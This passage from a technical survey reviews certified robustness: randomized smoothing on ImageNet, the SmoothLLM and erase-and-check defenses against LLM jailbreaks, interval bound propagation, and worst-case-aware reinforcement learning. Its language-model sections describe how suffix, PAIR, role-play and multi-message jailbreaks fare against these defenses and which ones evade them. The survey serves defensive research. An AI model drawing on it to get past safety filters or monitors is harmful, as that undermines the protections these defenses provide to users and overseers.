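*LipNeXt* (2026), which develops certificates without sampling, argues that even a 0.1% error rate is too high where security is critical, and that lowering it takes many more noisy copies. The extra computation seems to me the more serious problem, since few image classifiers otherwise have error rates that low.

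### Certified accuracy on ImageNet

Certified accuracy at a given radius is the share of test pictures that a classifier labels correctly and certifies to at least that radius. In 2019, Cohen and colleagues reached 49% at radius 0.5, 37% at radius 1.0 and 12% at radius 3.0 on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Certificates computed layer by layer didn't yet work for networks as large as those used on ImageNet. The noise lowered ordinary accuracy, which was 67% for the classifier used at radius 0.5 and 44% for the one used at radius 3.0.

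The largest improvement since then came from cleaning up the noisy copies before classifying them. *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (2022) does this with a diffusion model, an image generator that works by removing noise. It then passes the cleaned copies to a large existing classifier that gets 88.6% of normal pictures right. Neither model needed training on attacks. The proof holds for any *f*, including the denoiser and classifier combined.

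Wizwand's *Certified Accuracy on ImageNet (val)*, an online list of benchmark results, gives this method 70.6% at radius 0.5 and 52.4% at radius 1.0. A newer method, *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun et al., 2026), adjusts the amount of noise to each picture. It is listed at 60.6% and 48% at those radii, and at 17% at radius 2.0, which the two listed versions of the diffusion method can't certify because they use too little noise. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) still uses the 2022 method as its baseline, so 70.6% is probably at or near the best result at radius 0.5. Much of the gain since 2019 came from larger and better models, such as DINOv2.

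Randomized smoothing already takes a lot of computation and diffusion adds more, so recent work tries to reduce it. *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising* (2025) trains one model to handle noisy pictures in a single step, and beats classical smoothing with a fraction of the computation diffusion needs. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) speeds up certification almost tenfold by calculating the effect of noise on a linear approximation of the network. Its reported accuracies are very high, but the reliability of its certificates depends on how accurate the approximation is.

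Researchers have often measured progress by the average certified radius. Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025) argue in *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* that the field should stop using it. The formula for *R* suggests why, since a developer can raise the average by working on pictures that were already safe. With σ = 0.5, raising *p* from 0.99 to 0.999 on an easy picture adds 0.38 to its radius. Raising the correct label's probability from 0.4 to 0.6 on a hard picture adds only 0.13, even though it can turn a wrong answer into a right one.

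Smoothing also compares well with adversarial training for image classifiers. *Adversarial Robustification via Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024) added a diffusion denoiser to an ordinary ResNet-50 and raised its robust accuracy at radius 0.5 from 5.2% to 57.0%. This was better than adversarial training on the full ImageNet training set, although the denoiser had been trained on a great deal of other data.

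### SmoothLLM

Randomized smoothing for text replaces characters, since a character can't be adjusted slightly the way a pixel's brightness can. *SmoothLLM* (Robey, Wong and colleagues, 2023) makes *N* copies of a prompt and randomly changes, say, 10% of the characters in each. The language model answers every copy, a judge program decides which answers are jailbreaks, and the user receives an answer that agrees with the majority. The method needs no training and works with any model the defender can query.

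Attacks such as GCG add a machine-generated string, or suffix, to a harmful request. SmoothLLM relies on these suffixes being brittle, since changing a few characters often stops them from working. GCG succeeded on 98% of requests against Vicuna, a small open model, but on fewer than 1% once SmoothLLM voted over enough noisy copies of each request.

If each copy independently defeats the attack with probability α, the defense succeeds with probability

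$$\sum_{j\ge N/2}\frac{N!}{j!\,(N-j)!}\;\alpha^{j}\,(1-\alpha)^{N-j}.$$

Here *j* is the number of copies that defeat the attack. Voting raises the chance of success only if α is above 0.5. With 11 copies and α = 0.7, the sum is about 0.92, but if α is 0.4, the vote lowers the chance of success to about 0.25.

To calculate α, Robey and colleagues assume that a suffix is "*k*-unstable", meaning that the jailbreak fails exactly when at least *k* of the suffix's characters change. For Llama 2, the average attacked prompt had 168 characters, about 96 of them in the suffix. Changing 10% of the prompt affects 16 characters, about nine of them in the suffix. An attack with *k* = 5 would therefore fail on nearly every copy.

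This guarantee is much weaker than the one for images. The defender can estimate Cohen's *p* by running the classifier on the image, but *k* is a property of the attack, and no one can measure it for an attack that doesn't exist yet. The theorem guarantees only that voting will stop attacks that random typos stop.

The assumption also fails for known attacks. Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, changed more and more characters in attacks on two small models and found that the success rate decayed gradually and didn't drop to zero at any particular *k*. They replace the assumption with a looser one, that an attack still succeeds with probability at most ε after *k* or more changes. This gives

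$$\alpha\ge(1-\varepsilon)\,\Pr[\text{at least }k\text{ suffix characters change}].$$

For GCG on Llama 2, Kumarappan and Mehrotra's fitted curve falls to 5% at six changes, and they estimate that ten copies are then typically enough for a 95% chance of stopping the attack. The repair makes the calculation more realistic, but the defender still has to measure ε on existing attacks, so for a new attack the 95% is a forecast based on old ones. They also assume that the attacker doesn't adapt to the random copies.

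SmoothLLM did less well against PAIR, which writes fluent prompts without a brittle suffix. It lowered PAIR's success rate from 82% to 47% on Vicuna and from 50% to 25% on GPT-4. Against GCG, a simple filter that blocks improbable text worked about as well as SmoothLLM. The random changes also hurt normal use. Changing 5% of characters lowered Llama 2's score on a test of everyday reasoning from 76.7% to 70.3%. Robey and colleagues reduced this loss with a variant that uses the vote only to detect attacks and then answers the original prompt.

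### Erase-and-check

*Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) gets a real certificate for text by deleting tokens instead of changing characters. Its method, erase-and-check, runs a safety filter on the prompt and on shortened versions of it, and blocks the prompt if the filter flags any version.

Suppose an attacker adds six tokens to the end of a harmful request, and the defender is prepared to delete up to *d* = 10 tokens. The procedure checks the full prompt, then the prompt without its last token, without its last two, and so on. After six deletions, only the original request remains. If the filter recognizes that request as harmful, the attack fails, whatever the six tokens were. The defender doesn't know the length of the suffix, so must try every length from 0 to *d*, which takes *d* + 1 checks.

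If the attacker can insert tokens elsewhere, the defender must also try every position. For a 40-token prompt and *d* = 20, the numbers are:

| Where the attacker may add up to 20 tokens | Checks needed |
|---|---|
| At the end | 21 |
| In one block anywhere | 611 |
| Scattered anywhere | about 619 billion |

With a small, fast filter, Kumar and colleagues needed at most 0.3 seconds per prompt to handle a single block of up to 30 tokens. For scattered tokens, the time rose from 0.32 seconds at *d* = 2 to 28 seconds at *d* = 6. Their harmless test prompts averaged only about 14 tokens, and a 2,000-token document would require about 40,000 checks even for a single block of up to 20 tokens.

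The theorem compares the whole procedure with its filter:

$$\text{detection rate on attacked requests}\;\ge\;\text{filter's detection rate on the plain requests}.$$

The guarantee therefore depends on how well the filter recognizes plain harmful requests. As the filter, Llama 2 recognized 92% of them, so the certified rate was 92%. A small classifier trained on 400 harmful requests, along with harmless ones, recognized all 120 harmful requests held back for testing. Its training used no attacks, but the test requests came from the same collection as the training requests, so the 100% rate is little evidence that it would recognize new kinds of harmful requests.

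Blocking a prompt when any version looks harmful gives a stronger certificate than a majority vote could. Kumar and colleagues prove that a vote over the same shortened prompts can't certify suffixes longer than *d*/2. But blocking on any version also creates more chances to refuse a harmless prompt. For example, deleting the last word of "Explain how to build a bomb shelter" makes it look harmful. In the tests with suffixes, the false refusal rate was at most about 3% with Llama 2 and 2% with the small classifier. Llama 2 did worse when the procedure had to check for insertions anywhere in the prompt.

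### Rephrased and role-play requests

Neither text guarantee covers a request that the attacker has reworded. Erase-and-check deletes tokens to recover the original request, which fails if the original wording isn't in the prompt. A role-play prompt might contain the request word for word, but the surrounding story is usually far longer than *d* tokens. SmoothLLM's guarantee assumes an adversarial suffix that stops working when a few characters change, but a story still makes sense with a few typos.

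*Breaking the Assumptions* (Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy, 2026) tested 100 role-play, rephrased and similar jailbreaks from public sources on six open models with 14 to 35 billion parameters. The attacker had only black-box access and didn't adapt to the defense. The average attack success rate per prompt was 13.3% with no defense, 15.2% with SmoothLLM and 13.2% with erase-and-check. The erase-and-check rate was the same whether the procedure deleted up to 10%, 30% or 50% of the prompt.

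The small differences between these averages mean little. With erase-and-check, the success rate against one model rose from 0% to 11%, but this is probably due to random variation or some detail of the setup, since a filter that can only block prompts has no obvious way to make a model more compliant. SmoothLLM's increase from 24% to 38% on Microsoft's Phi-4 is harder to dismiss. Pratap and colleagues suggest that typos disrupt the wording the model has learned to refuse. But this result is only modestly significant, and it is the largest increase among 30 combinations of model and defense.

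Voting over paraphrases doesn't solve the problem either. *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (2024) replaces random typos with rewrites that keep the meaning, and reports a better balance of safety and usefulness than earlier defenses against three automated attacks. But a faithful paraphrase also preserves a role-play jailbreak, and in the 2026 audit, attacks on this defense had an average success rate of 16%.

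The choice of model mattered far more than the choice of defense. Four of the six models refused all 100 prompts without any added protection, while IBM's Granite 4.1 complied with 56. But when the attacker spread a request over four messages, with a monitor checking the conversation, the success rate against those four models ranged from 5% to 76%.

### Adaptive attackers and attack-trained models

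Robey and colleagues tested an adaptive attack on SmoothLLM. GCG needs gradients, and SmoothLLM's random changes and vote have no usable gradient, so the team attacked a substitute that randomly changes tokens instead of characters. The resulting suffixes worked no better against SmoothLLM than ordinary GCG suffixes. This is weak evidence of security, because it may only reflect gradient masking. PAIR, which needs no gradients, still jailbroke Vicuna behind SmoothLLM almost half the time without being adapted to the defense.

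Kumar and colleagues adapted GCG to attack their small filter directly. Twelve added tokens reduced the filter's detection rate to zero when it was used alone. The full erase-and-check procedure still detects a harmful request with a suffix of up to *d* tokens, as long as the filter detects the request without the suffix. Two faster versions, which try only some of the deletions and have no such guarantee, still caught more than 90% of the attacks. But the attack targeted only the filter, and one that also accounted for how these versions choose deletions might succeed more often.

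None of these text studies includes an attack-trained model as a baseline. Robey and colleagues ruled out adversarial training because it took too much compute for language models, which was reasonable in 2023, before continuous training greatly reduced the compute needed. The closest available comparison is between SmoothLLM and MixAT. MixAT nearly stopped PAIR but was weaker against GCG, and SmoothLLM showed the reverse. The two were tested on different models and requests, with different judges, so these results can't show which defense is better. SmoothLLM can also run on top of an attack-trained model.

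## Training against a worst-case bound

Randomized smoothing gets its certificate by running a network on many noisy copies of an input. A defender can also use the network's weights to calculate a limit on the damage that any allowed change to the input could do. The defender can then train the network to lower that limit without having to run an attack.

Mądry's adversarial training aims at the highest loss an allowed change can cause, but its search returns only the worst change it happens to find. A computed bound errs in the other direction:

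$$L_{\text{found}}\;\le\;\max_{\delta\in S}L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\;\le\;L_{\text{bound}}$$

A low bound guarantees that the true worst-case loss is also low, but a low loss under attack does not. In *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) show a handwritten eight that a small network still classified correctly after an attack had taken 200 steps from each of ten random starting points. An exhaustive search then found an allowed change that made the network classify it as a two.

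### Interval bound propagation

Interval bound propagation (IBP) replaces every number in the network with a range. For example, a neuron might compute max(0, 2*a* − *b*), where the attacker can put *a* anywhere from 0.9 to 1.1 and *b* anywhere from 0.4 to 0.6. The lowest value of 2*a* − *b* comes from the smallest *a* and the largest *b*, which gives 1.8 − 0.6 = 1.2. The highest is 2.2 − 0.4 = 1.8. Both are positive, so taking the maximum with zero changes nothing. Two calculations are therefore enough to bound the output between 1.2 and 1.8 for every pair of inputs the attacker can choose.

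For a whole layer, it is quicker to store each range as a center μ and a radius *r*. If *W* holds the layer's weights and *c* its constants, the new centers and radii are

$$\mu'=W\mu+c,\qquad r'=|W|\,r,$$

where |*W*| is *W* without its minus signs. In the example, the center is 2 × 1 − 0.5 = 1.5 and the radius is 2 × 0.1 + 1 × 0.1 = 0.3, which again gives 1.2 to 1.8. Bounding a whole network this way costs about as much as running it twice.

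The calculation ends with a range of possible scores for each label. In the worst case, the right label gets its lowest score and all the others get their highest. If the right label still scores highest, the calculation certifies that no allowed change can alter the network's answer. Suppose the right label scores between 3 and 5. If no other label can exceed 2, the picture is certified. If another label might reach 3.5, the calculation can't settle whether an allowed change could alter the answer, because the scores of 3 and 3.5 may never occur together.

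### Wider intervals and tighter relaxations

Intervals widen from layer to layer because they don't include information about which values occur together. Suppose the example has a second neuron, max(0, 2*a* + *b*), whose output lies between 2.2 and 2.8. If the next layer subtracts the first neuron from the second, *a* cancels and the true result is 2*b*, which lies between 0.8 and 1.2. IBP uses only the two neurons' ranges and returns 0.4 to 1.6, which is three times as wide. Later layers start from this overestimate and add to it.

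*Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) gives a small example in which the gap between the computed bound and the true values grows forever. A system holds two numbers, and each step rotates them by 45 degrees, shrinks them by about 15% and adds a small input. The true values never exceed about 4.7 times the largest input. But the box of intervals can't rotate, so it has to grow to enclose its rotated image. After 20 steps, it reaches about 93 times the largest input, and it keeps growing by about 20% a step.

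Convex relaxations are tighter than intervals because they keep some of the relationships between values. Suppose the input *x* to max(0, *x*) lies between −1 and 2. The graph bends at zero, so the smallest convex shape containing it is a triangle with corners at (−1, 0), (0, 0) and (2, 2). When *x* is 0, the true output is 0, but the triangle allows outputs up to 0.67 and an interval allows outputs up to 2. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) states that a valid shape must include every output that a real input can produce, though it may also include outputs that no real input can produce.

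In the two-neuron example, a method that keeps these relationships would cancel *a* and get the exact answer. Tracking them is slow, though. On a small digit network, Gowal and colleagues needed 1.5 seconds for one pass through the data with ordinary training, 3.5 seconds with IBP and 8.5 seconds with adversarial training. A tighter relaxation took two minutes. Computing the exact worst case is NP-hard, so every known method can take exponentially long on large networks.

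### Certified training

To turn the bound into a training loss, Gowal and colleagues combine two terms:

$$L=\kappa\,\ell(z,y)+(1-\kappa)\,\ell(\hat z,y)$$

Here *z* holds the network's scores for the unaltered picture, *ẑ* holds the worst-case scores from IBP, and ℓ is the usual loss for the right label *y*. The ranges in an untrained network are so wide that the second term would make training unstable. The trainer therefore starts with changes of size zero and κ = 1, then slowly enlarges the changes and lowers κ to one half.

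During training, the network adapts to IBP's crude bound. On CIFAR-10, with changes of up to 8/255 of the color scale, IBP bounded the trained network's worst-case error at 68.4%, and a much slower exact solver lowered this only to 68.0%. Training on tighter relaxations usually gives worse networks, probably because the resulting loss is harder to minimize, so researchers mostly train with IBP and save the tighter methods for checking the finished network.

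Plain IBP training uses no attacks, but most of the leading methods that followed it do. SABR uses an attack to find a damaging point, then computes intervals over a small box around it. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) introduces AD-CERT, which combines IBP with attacks and trains the network to imitate a "teacher" that was itself trained with attacks. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) describes recent methods as mixtures of adversarial training and bounds. With such a mixture, the training loss may fall below the true worst-case loss. The certificates are still valid because a separate verifier produces them after training.

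### Certified and measured accuracy

The table compares results on CIFAR-10 for two sizes of change. Each cell gives accuracy on normal pictures, accuracy under AutoAttack (a standard package of four attacks), and certified accuracy, in that order. The first three rows come from Melis and colleagues and use the same kind of seven-layer network. The last row shows the model with the highest accuracy under attack among the 98 attack-trained models that Bunzel (2026) compares in *VanillaBench*.

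| Training | Changes up to 2/255: normal / attacked / certified | Changes up to 8/255: normal / attacked / certified |
|---|---|---|
| Plain IBP (attack-free) | 67.5% / not given / 56.0% | 48.5% / not given / 35.3% |
| AD-CERT (bounds and attacks) | 79.2% / 68.4% / 65.1% | 53.7% / 36.7% / 35.8% |
| AD-CERT's attack-trained teacher | 88.7% / 72.4% / about 0% | 73.6% / 42.0% / about 0% |
| Best attack-trained model | not given | 93.6% / 75.3% / not given |

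Certified accuracy is a lower limit on a network's accuracy against the worst allowed attack, and measured accuracy is an upper limit. For AD-CERT at 8/255, the two are less than a point apart, so we know its worst-case accuracy almost exactly. The teacher's worst-case accuracy could be anywhere from about zero to 42%. Its lower limit is about zero because the verifier couldn't certify any of the first ten pictures within 1,000 seconds each, which doesn't show that attacks on them exist.

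On the same network, certified training lowers accuracy by about 5 points under attack at 8/255 and about 20 points on normal pictures. The best attack-trained model scores about 40 points higher than the certified one on both measures, partly because it is much bigger. It also uses *MeanSparse* (2024), a method that flattens small variations in the features of an adversarially trained network. Flattening could hide gradients from an attack, so the 75.3% may be too high, but a better attack would have to lower it drastically to reach the certified figures.

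Leaving attacks out of training lowers certified accuracy only slightly at 8/255, where plain IBP is half a point behind AD-CERT, but at 2/255 plain IBP is 9 points behind. SortNet, a different design whose layers cannot magnify a change to the input, certifies 40.4% at 8/255, but its certified accuracy at 2/255 is lower than AD-CERT's.

Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, retuned four methods and concluded that progress at larger sizes has stalled since IBP appeared. They also found that researchers commonly tune their settings on the test pictures, which inflates the results. Every method did worse when tuned on separate pictures. Verifying one method's networks at 2/255 took 1,311 hours of computing, although a shorter time limit per picture cut this to 208 hours with almost no effect on the comparison.

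Larger pictures are even harder to certify. In 2018, Gowal and colleagues certified 6.1% of the pictures in a shrunken version of ImageNet against pixel changes of just 1/255. This was an achievement at the time, since random guessing would get 0.1%, but the network classified only 16% of normal pictures correctly. A network trained on attacks classified 48% of pictures correctly normally and 30% under attack.

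### What the certificate leaves out

As with smoothing, the certificate covers every attack within its set, however the attacker finds it. But the set is narrow and excludes some changes that people barely notice. Brightening a whole picture by a tenth of the color scale changes every value by about 25/255, three times the larger limit in the table. Shifting a picture sideways by one pixel can turn a black pixel white, a change of 255/255.

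The network may still resist some of these changes, just as attack-trained networks partly resisted the held-out attacks in Kang's experiments. Melis et al. and Kaulen et al. tested only changes with a limit per color value, so their results don't show whether certified networks have the same partial protection. A developer can enlarge the set, but accuracy falls quickly. Raising the limit from 2/255 to 8/255 lowered AD-CERT's certified accuracy from 65% to 36% and its accuracy on normal pictures from 79% to 54%.

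### Distributionally robust optimization

Instead of limiting the change to each picture, a trainer can limit how far the data as a whole may differ from the training data. Distributionally robust optimization minimizes the worst average loss over a set 𝒬 of possible data distributions:

$$\min_\theta\;\max_{Q\in\mathcal Q}\;\mathbb E_{(x,y)\sim Q}\big[L(\theta,x,y)\big]$$

The protection depends on how the trainer chooses 𝒬. *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training* (Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi, 2017) uses all distributions within a certain Wasserstein distance of the training data. This distance is the smallest average change per example needed to turn one collection of data into the other. If change is measured by how far a picture moves, an average limit of 0.1 lets an attacker move every picture by 0.1, or one picture in ten by 1.0.

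Searching over all these distributions would be hopeless, so Sinha and colleagues charge the attacker a price γ per unit of cost *c*. For each training picture, they look for the altered picture *x*′ that does the most damage after paying:

$$\varphi(x)=\max_{x'}\big[L(\theta,x',y)-\gamma\,c(x',x)\big]$$

By this definition, the loss on any altered picture is at most φ(*x*) plus γ times the cost of the alteration. Averaging over the data shows that an attacker with average budget ρ can't push the average loss above γρ plus the average of φ. This certifies the average loss over the whole population, but not the loss on any particular picture.

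Wasserstein training has to find *x*′ for every picture, which it does with gradient steps. It therefore generates attacks and is attack-trained in the sense used here, even though it needs no list of known attacks. If the loss is smooth and the penalty for changing the picture is high enough, the search provably comes close to the true maximum. When the penalty is low, which allows bigger changes, this guarantee no longer holds.

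Group versions leave the inputs unchanged. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019) divides the data into groups named in advance and defines 𝒬 as the set of all mixtures of those groups. The worst mixture consists only of the group with the highest loss. If three groups have average losses of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.9, no mixture can have an average loss above 0.9, so training concentrates on the third group. The method is attack-free if none of the groups consists of attacks.

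Its protection is correspondingly modest. A classifier trained on birds photographed over land and over water would be prepared for a change in the proportions, but not for altered pixels or a kind of background that nobody named. Even for the named groups, a large network can have a low loss in training and a much higher one on new data, unless the trainer restrains it from fitting the training examples too closely. Choosing a very broad 𝒬 doesn't solve the problem, because the model then sacrifices accuracy to prepare for implausible data. (Pessimistic methods in reinforcement learning involve a similar choice.)

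### Word substitutions

Bounds work for text when someone can list the allowed changes. *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2019) lets an attacker replace every word of a movie review with one of up to eight similar words. A typical review then has about 10³¹ versions, too many to check one by one. The paper instead computes the smallest box that contains the embeddings of each word and its substitutes, then applies IBP to those boxes.

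Against an attacker searching for word substitutions that cause errors, the IBP-trained models classified 75% of reviews correctly. Ordinary training gave 8%, and adding examples with substituted words to the training data gave 35%. In earlier work, each substitution affected which ones the attacker could make next, which Jia and colleagues call a "hard-to-define attack surface". They instead fixed the list of allowed substitutes using the original sentence alone.

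*Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond* (2020) extended this kind of training to transformers, the design behind most current language models. Xie and Alanwar recently applied IBP to small models that read text one word at a time and keep a fixed-size memory. Their certificates hold no matter how many times a passage with substituted words is repeated before the document. With these certificates, one type of model stayed above 80% accuracy on a classification task, but the better-known Mamba design fell below 78% in two of three training runs.

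### Why the bounds don't reach large language models

Transformers are hard to bound because their attention layers multiply pairs of numbers that both depend on the input. Ataei (2026), in *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention*, proves that finding the worst case is NP-hard even for a single attention unit, or "head", reading two tokens. Ataei also gives an approximate bound that is typically four to twenty times tighter than standard ones on the heads of GPT-2 small, a 2019 model. Each bound covers only one head, and the model has 144 heads feeding into one another over 12 layers.

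Work on whole transformers uses much smaller models. In *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026) describe the field as at "a very early stage" and test ten small sentiment classifiers, including a miniature version of the BERT language model. For large models, *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) concludes that interval bounds are currently difficult to scale. Chatbot output is a further problem because a chatbot writes hundreds of tokens, each depending on the ones before, whereas a classifier's answer depends on one comparison of scores. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) derives bounds for classification and leaves their transfer to generated text as an open problem.

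More computing power would not settle which inputs to certify. Liu and colleagues let the embedding of each chosen word move by a small distance. This set is convenient, but *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models* (2025) points out that replacing one token with another can move the embedding further than the certified distance. Such a certificate may cover infinitely many inputs that nobody can type but no alternative sentence, and the proof does not extend beyond the inputs it covers. Continuous adversarial training has the same mismatch, but its developers could at least measure whether the protection carried over to real text.

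Some recent certification work starts from real sentences. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) certifies properties of attention heads over regions built from sets of five paraphrases. This is useful for studying what a head does, but a defender worried about five known sentences could run the model on each one. *Harnessing non-adversarial robustness in large language models* (2026) offers certificates for random changes that preserve a prompt's meaning, but these provide little assurance against an attacker who chooses the changes.

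To certify a chatbot against jailbreaks, a defender would need a set containing all rephrasings of a harmful request. Lists of synonyms leave out almost all of them. The set of all messages under 200 words contains every short rephrasing, but it also contains every short harmless question, so a model certified to refuse the whole set would be useless. Defining a set between these extremes requires a rule that decides whether any given text asks for the same harmful thing, and a defender who had that rule could use it to filter messages instead of certifying the model.

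## Pessimistic value estimates in reinforcement learning

A classifier makes one decision per picture, but a robot or a game-playing program makes thousands in a row, and a small mistake can have serious consequences many steps later. *Efficient Adversarial Training without Attacking* (Liang, Sun and colleagues, 2022) extends worst-case bounds to such sequences of decisions. Its method, WocaR-RL (worst-case-aware robust reinforcement learning), estimates the lowest total reward that an attacker could force on an agent, then trains the agent to raise it, without training an attacker.

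### Policies, values and false observations

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error. At each step it observes the state of its surroundings, takes an action and receives a numerical reward. Its policy is the rule that turns observations into actions. The value of an action is the total reward the agent can expect after taking it, with later rewards counting for less. With a discount factor of 0.9, a reward one step away counts for 90% of its size and a reward two steps away for 81%.

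In this threat model, the attacker changes what the agent observes but not the environment itself, as when someone tampers with a car's GPS signal. At every step, the attacker can change each number in the observation by at most ε. Researchers usually report how much reward the agent still earns under attack, rather than an attack success rate. The reward it earns without an attack shows how much the defense reduces normal performance.

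Some earlier defenses train the policy to choose nearly the same action when the observation changes slightly. Liang and colleagues use the example of an agent walking home past a bomb to explain why this may not be enough. A route close to the bomb and a wide detour both get the agent home when there is no attack. But on the close route, even a slightly wrong step can be fatal, so the detour is safer.

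The main attack-trained rival is ATLA (Alternating Training with Learned Adversaries), which trains an agent and its attacker in turn. The attacker is a second learning agent that gains whatever reward the first, the victim, loses. *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (2025) describes a later version, PA-ATLA, in which the attacker learns which way to push the victim's action and a numerical approximation then finds a false observation that has this effect. Both versions need extra experience to train the attacker, and a mediocre attacker makes the victim look safer than it is.

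### The worst-attack Bellman operator

Reinforcement learning usually computes values by working backwards. The value of an action is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of whatever the agent does next, and each such update is a "backup". WocaR-RL changes the second part:

$$(\underline{\mathcal T}^{\pi}Q)(s,a)=\mathbb{E}_{s'}\Big[R(s,a)+\gamma\min_{a'\in\mathcal A_{\text{adv}}(s',\pi)}Q(s',a')\Big]$$

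*Q*(*s*, *a*) is the current estimate of the value of action *a* in state *s*, *R* is the reward, γ is the discount factor and *s*′ is the next state. The set 𝒜_adv contains every action that an attacker could get policy π to choose in *s*′ by changing the observation within the limit ε. The minimum is the estimated value of the worst of these actions.

Suppose an action earns a reward of 1 and leads to a state with two possible actions, worth 10 and 2. An undisturbed agent would take the better one, so with a discount of 0.9 the ordinary estimate is 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10. If a false observation can make the agent take the worse action, the pessimistic estimate is 1 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.8. If training then makes the policy so stable that no allowed observation can change its choice, the agent always takes the better action and the pessimistic estimate rises to 10. The agent can therefore raise its worst-case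 value either by avoiding states where a wrong action loses a lot of reward or by becoming harder to mislead in them.

Repeating the backup brings the estimates closer to the true worst-case values. Liang and colleagues prove that each round multiplies the largest error by at most γ. With γ = 0.9, an error of 100 shrinks to about 0.5 after 50 rounds. The result covers every attacker who stays within ε, including one who sacrifices a little reward now to cause a bigger loss later.

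In practice, the estimate can be too low or too high. WocaR-RL uses convex relaxation to bound the policy's outputs, and the resulting set may include actions that no attacker could force. This makes the estimate too low, which is the safe direction. In a game with a handful of actions, a program can check each one. A robot's joints can move by any amount, so the method searches for the worst movement with 50 gradient steps. It may miss that movement, which would make the estimate too high. A neural network also has to learn the values from recorded experience and can get them wrong. The theorem therefore doesn't give a trained agent a certificate. In the experiments, the estimates followed the trend of the reward under the strongest attack, though on a different scale.

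### Training the policy on the estimate

The second part of WocaR-RL rewards the policy for choosing actions with a high worst-case value as well as a high ordinary value. In the version for Atari video games, the two values eventually get equal weight. Suppose the close route past the bomb has an ordinary value of 10 and a worst-case value of 2.8, while the detour has an ordinary value of 9 and a worst-case value of 8. The close route averages 6.4 and the detour 8.5, so the agent learns to take the detour. Giving the worst case more weight makes the agent more robust but lowers its reward when there is no attack.

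The third part trains the policy to act consistently, especially in states where the choice of action matters most. It weights each state by the gap between its best and worst action values:

$$w(s)=\max_{a_1}Q^{\pi}(s,a_1)-\min_{a_2}Q^{\pi}(s,a_2)$$

A state with action values of 10 and 2 has a weight of 8, while one with values of 10 and 9.5 has a weight of 0.5. The training loss multiplies this weight by the largest change that an allowed false observation can cause in the policy's output. In Pong, the weight was high when the ball was close to the agent's paddle and low when the paddle's movement hardly mattered.

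Whether this makes WocaR-RL fully attack-free depends on how the trainer finds that largest change. The pseudocode for simulated robots uses a noisy gradient search for the most disruptive observation, which amounts to generating small attacks during training. The paper's implementation notes instead mention convex relaxation, which needs no such search. Either way, no attacker acts in the environment and the agent needs no extra experience.

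### Results against learned attackers

Liang and colleagues trained new attackers against each finished agent, so the tests were adaptive. For the simulated robots, they trained 100 attackers of each learned type and reported the lowest reward. The strongest attack was usually PA-AD, a white-box method. PA-AD was a held-out attack for WocaR-RL but not for PA-ATLA, which trains against it.

Even so, WocaR-RL did better. On Walker, a simulated two-legged robot, its agent earned 2,722 under PA-AD, about 20% more than PA-ATLA's 2,248. Without an attack, the two earned almost the same. Liang and colleagues say their agent needed about half the training samples, but their table lists 2 million steps for WocaR-RL and 5 million for PA-ATLA. With only 2 million steps, PA-ATLA earned 1,987. The PA-ATLA agent had learned to hop on one leg, while the WocaR-RL agent lowered its body. Liang and colleagues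 suggest the hopping might be a sign of overfitting to one attacker, which is plausible but hard to judge from one robot's gait.

On the Atari game BankHeist, the attacker could change each pixel by up to 3/255 of its range. The PA-AD attack cut an undefended agent's reward from 1,308 to 102. Under the same attack, SA-DQN and RADIAL-DQN, two defenses that only stabilize the network's outputs, earned 489 and 508, while WocaR-RL earned 754. Without an attack, WocaR-RL earned 1,220, slightly less than the undefended agent.

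Neither of those two rival methods trained with a learned attacker. PA-ATLA does, and in a separate BankHeist comparison with a different learning algorithm, it earned 757 to WocaR-RL's 879. Both rewards varied by about 130 between games, so this lead is less impressive.

In RoadRunner, another Atari game, WocaR-RL's reward fell sharply as the attack grew stronger. It earned 44,156 without an attack and 38,954 when PA-AD could change pixels by 1/255. At 3/255 it earned only 8,239, which was more than six times RADIAL-DQN's 1,290 but over 80% below its own reward without an attack.

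The method covers only small, bounded changes to observations. It does not cover a sticker in front of a camera, which changes a few pixels by a large amount, and Liang and colleagues leave such patch attacks to future work. They note that the same operator could handle an attacker who tampers with the agent's actions, because the trainer would only need to replace 𝒜_adv with the set of actions the attacker can cause.

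### A larger test in 2026

*Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou, 2026) tested six defenses on three simulated robots, with 2,328 learned attackers per agent. WocaR-RL came last on all three. The table gives the lowest average reward under any attack in each study. The studies used different simulators and networks, so the figures are comparable only within a column.

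| Training method | Liang and colleagues: HalfCheetah / Hopper / Walker | Andam and colleagues: HalfCheetah / Hopper / Walker |
|---|---|---|
| WocaR-RL | 4,269 / 2,390 / 2,722 | −89 / 596 / 185 |
| PA-ATLA (attack-trained) | 3,840 / 1,529 / 2,248 | 1,934 / 615 / 1,624 |
| Stable outputs only | 2,512 / 856 / 1,042 | 3,796 / 1,129 / 401 |
| Advis | not tested | 4,111 / 1,569 / 2,155 |

Testing against more attackers probably explains part of the reversal. Andam and colleagues trained PA-AD attackers with 432 different settings and found that the best settings mostly differed between defenses. A small set of attackers can therefore miss a defense's weak point. They also found that an agent with a good average reward across attackers could still fail disastrously against a few of them.

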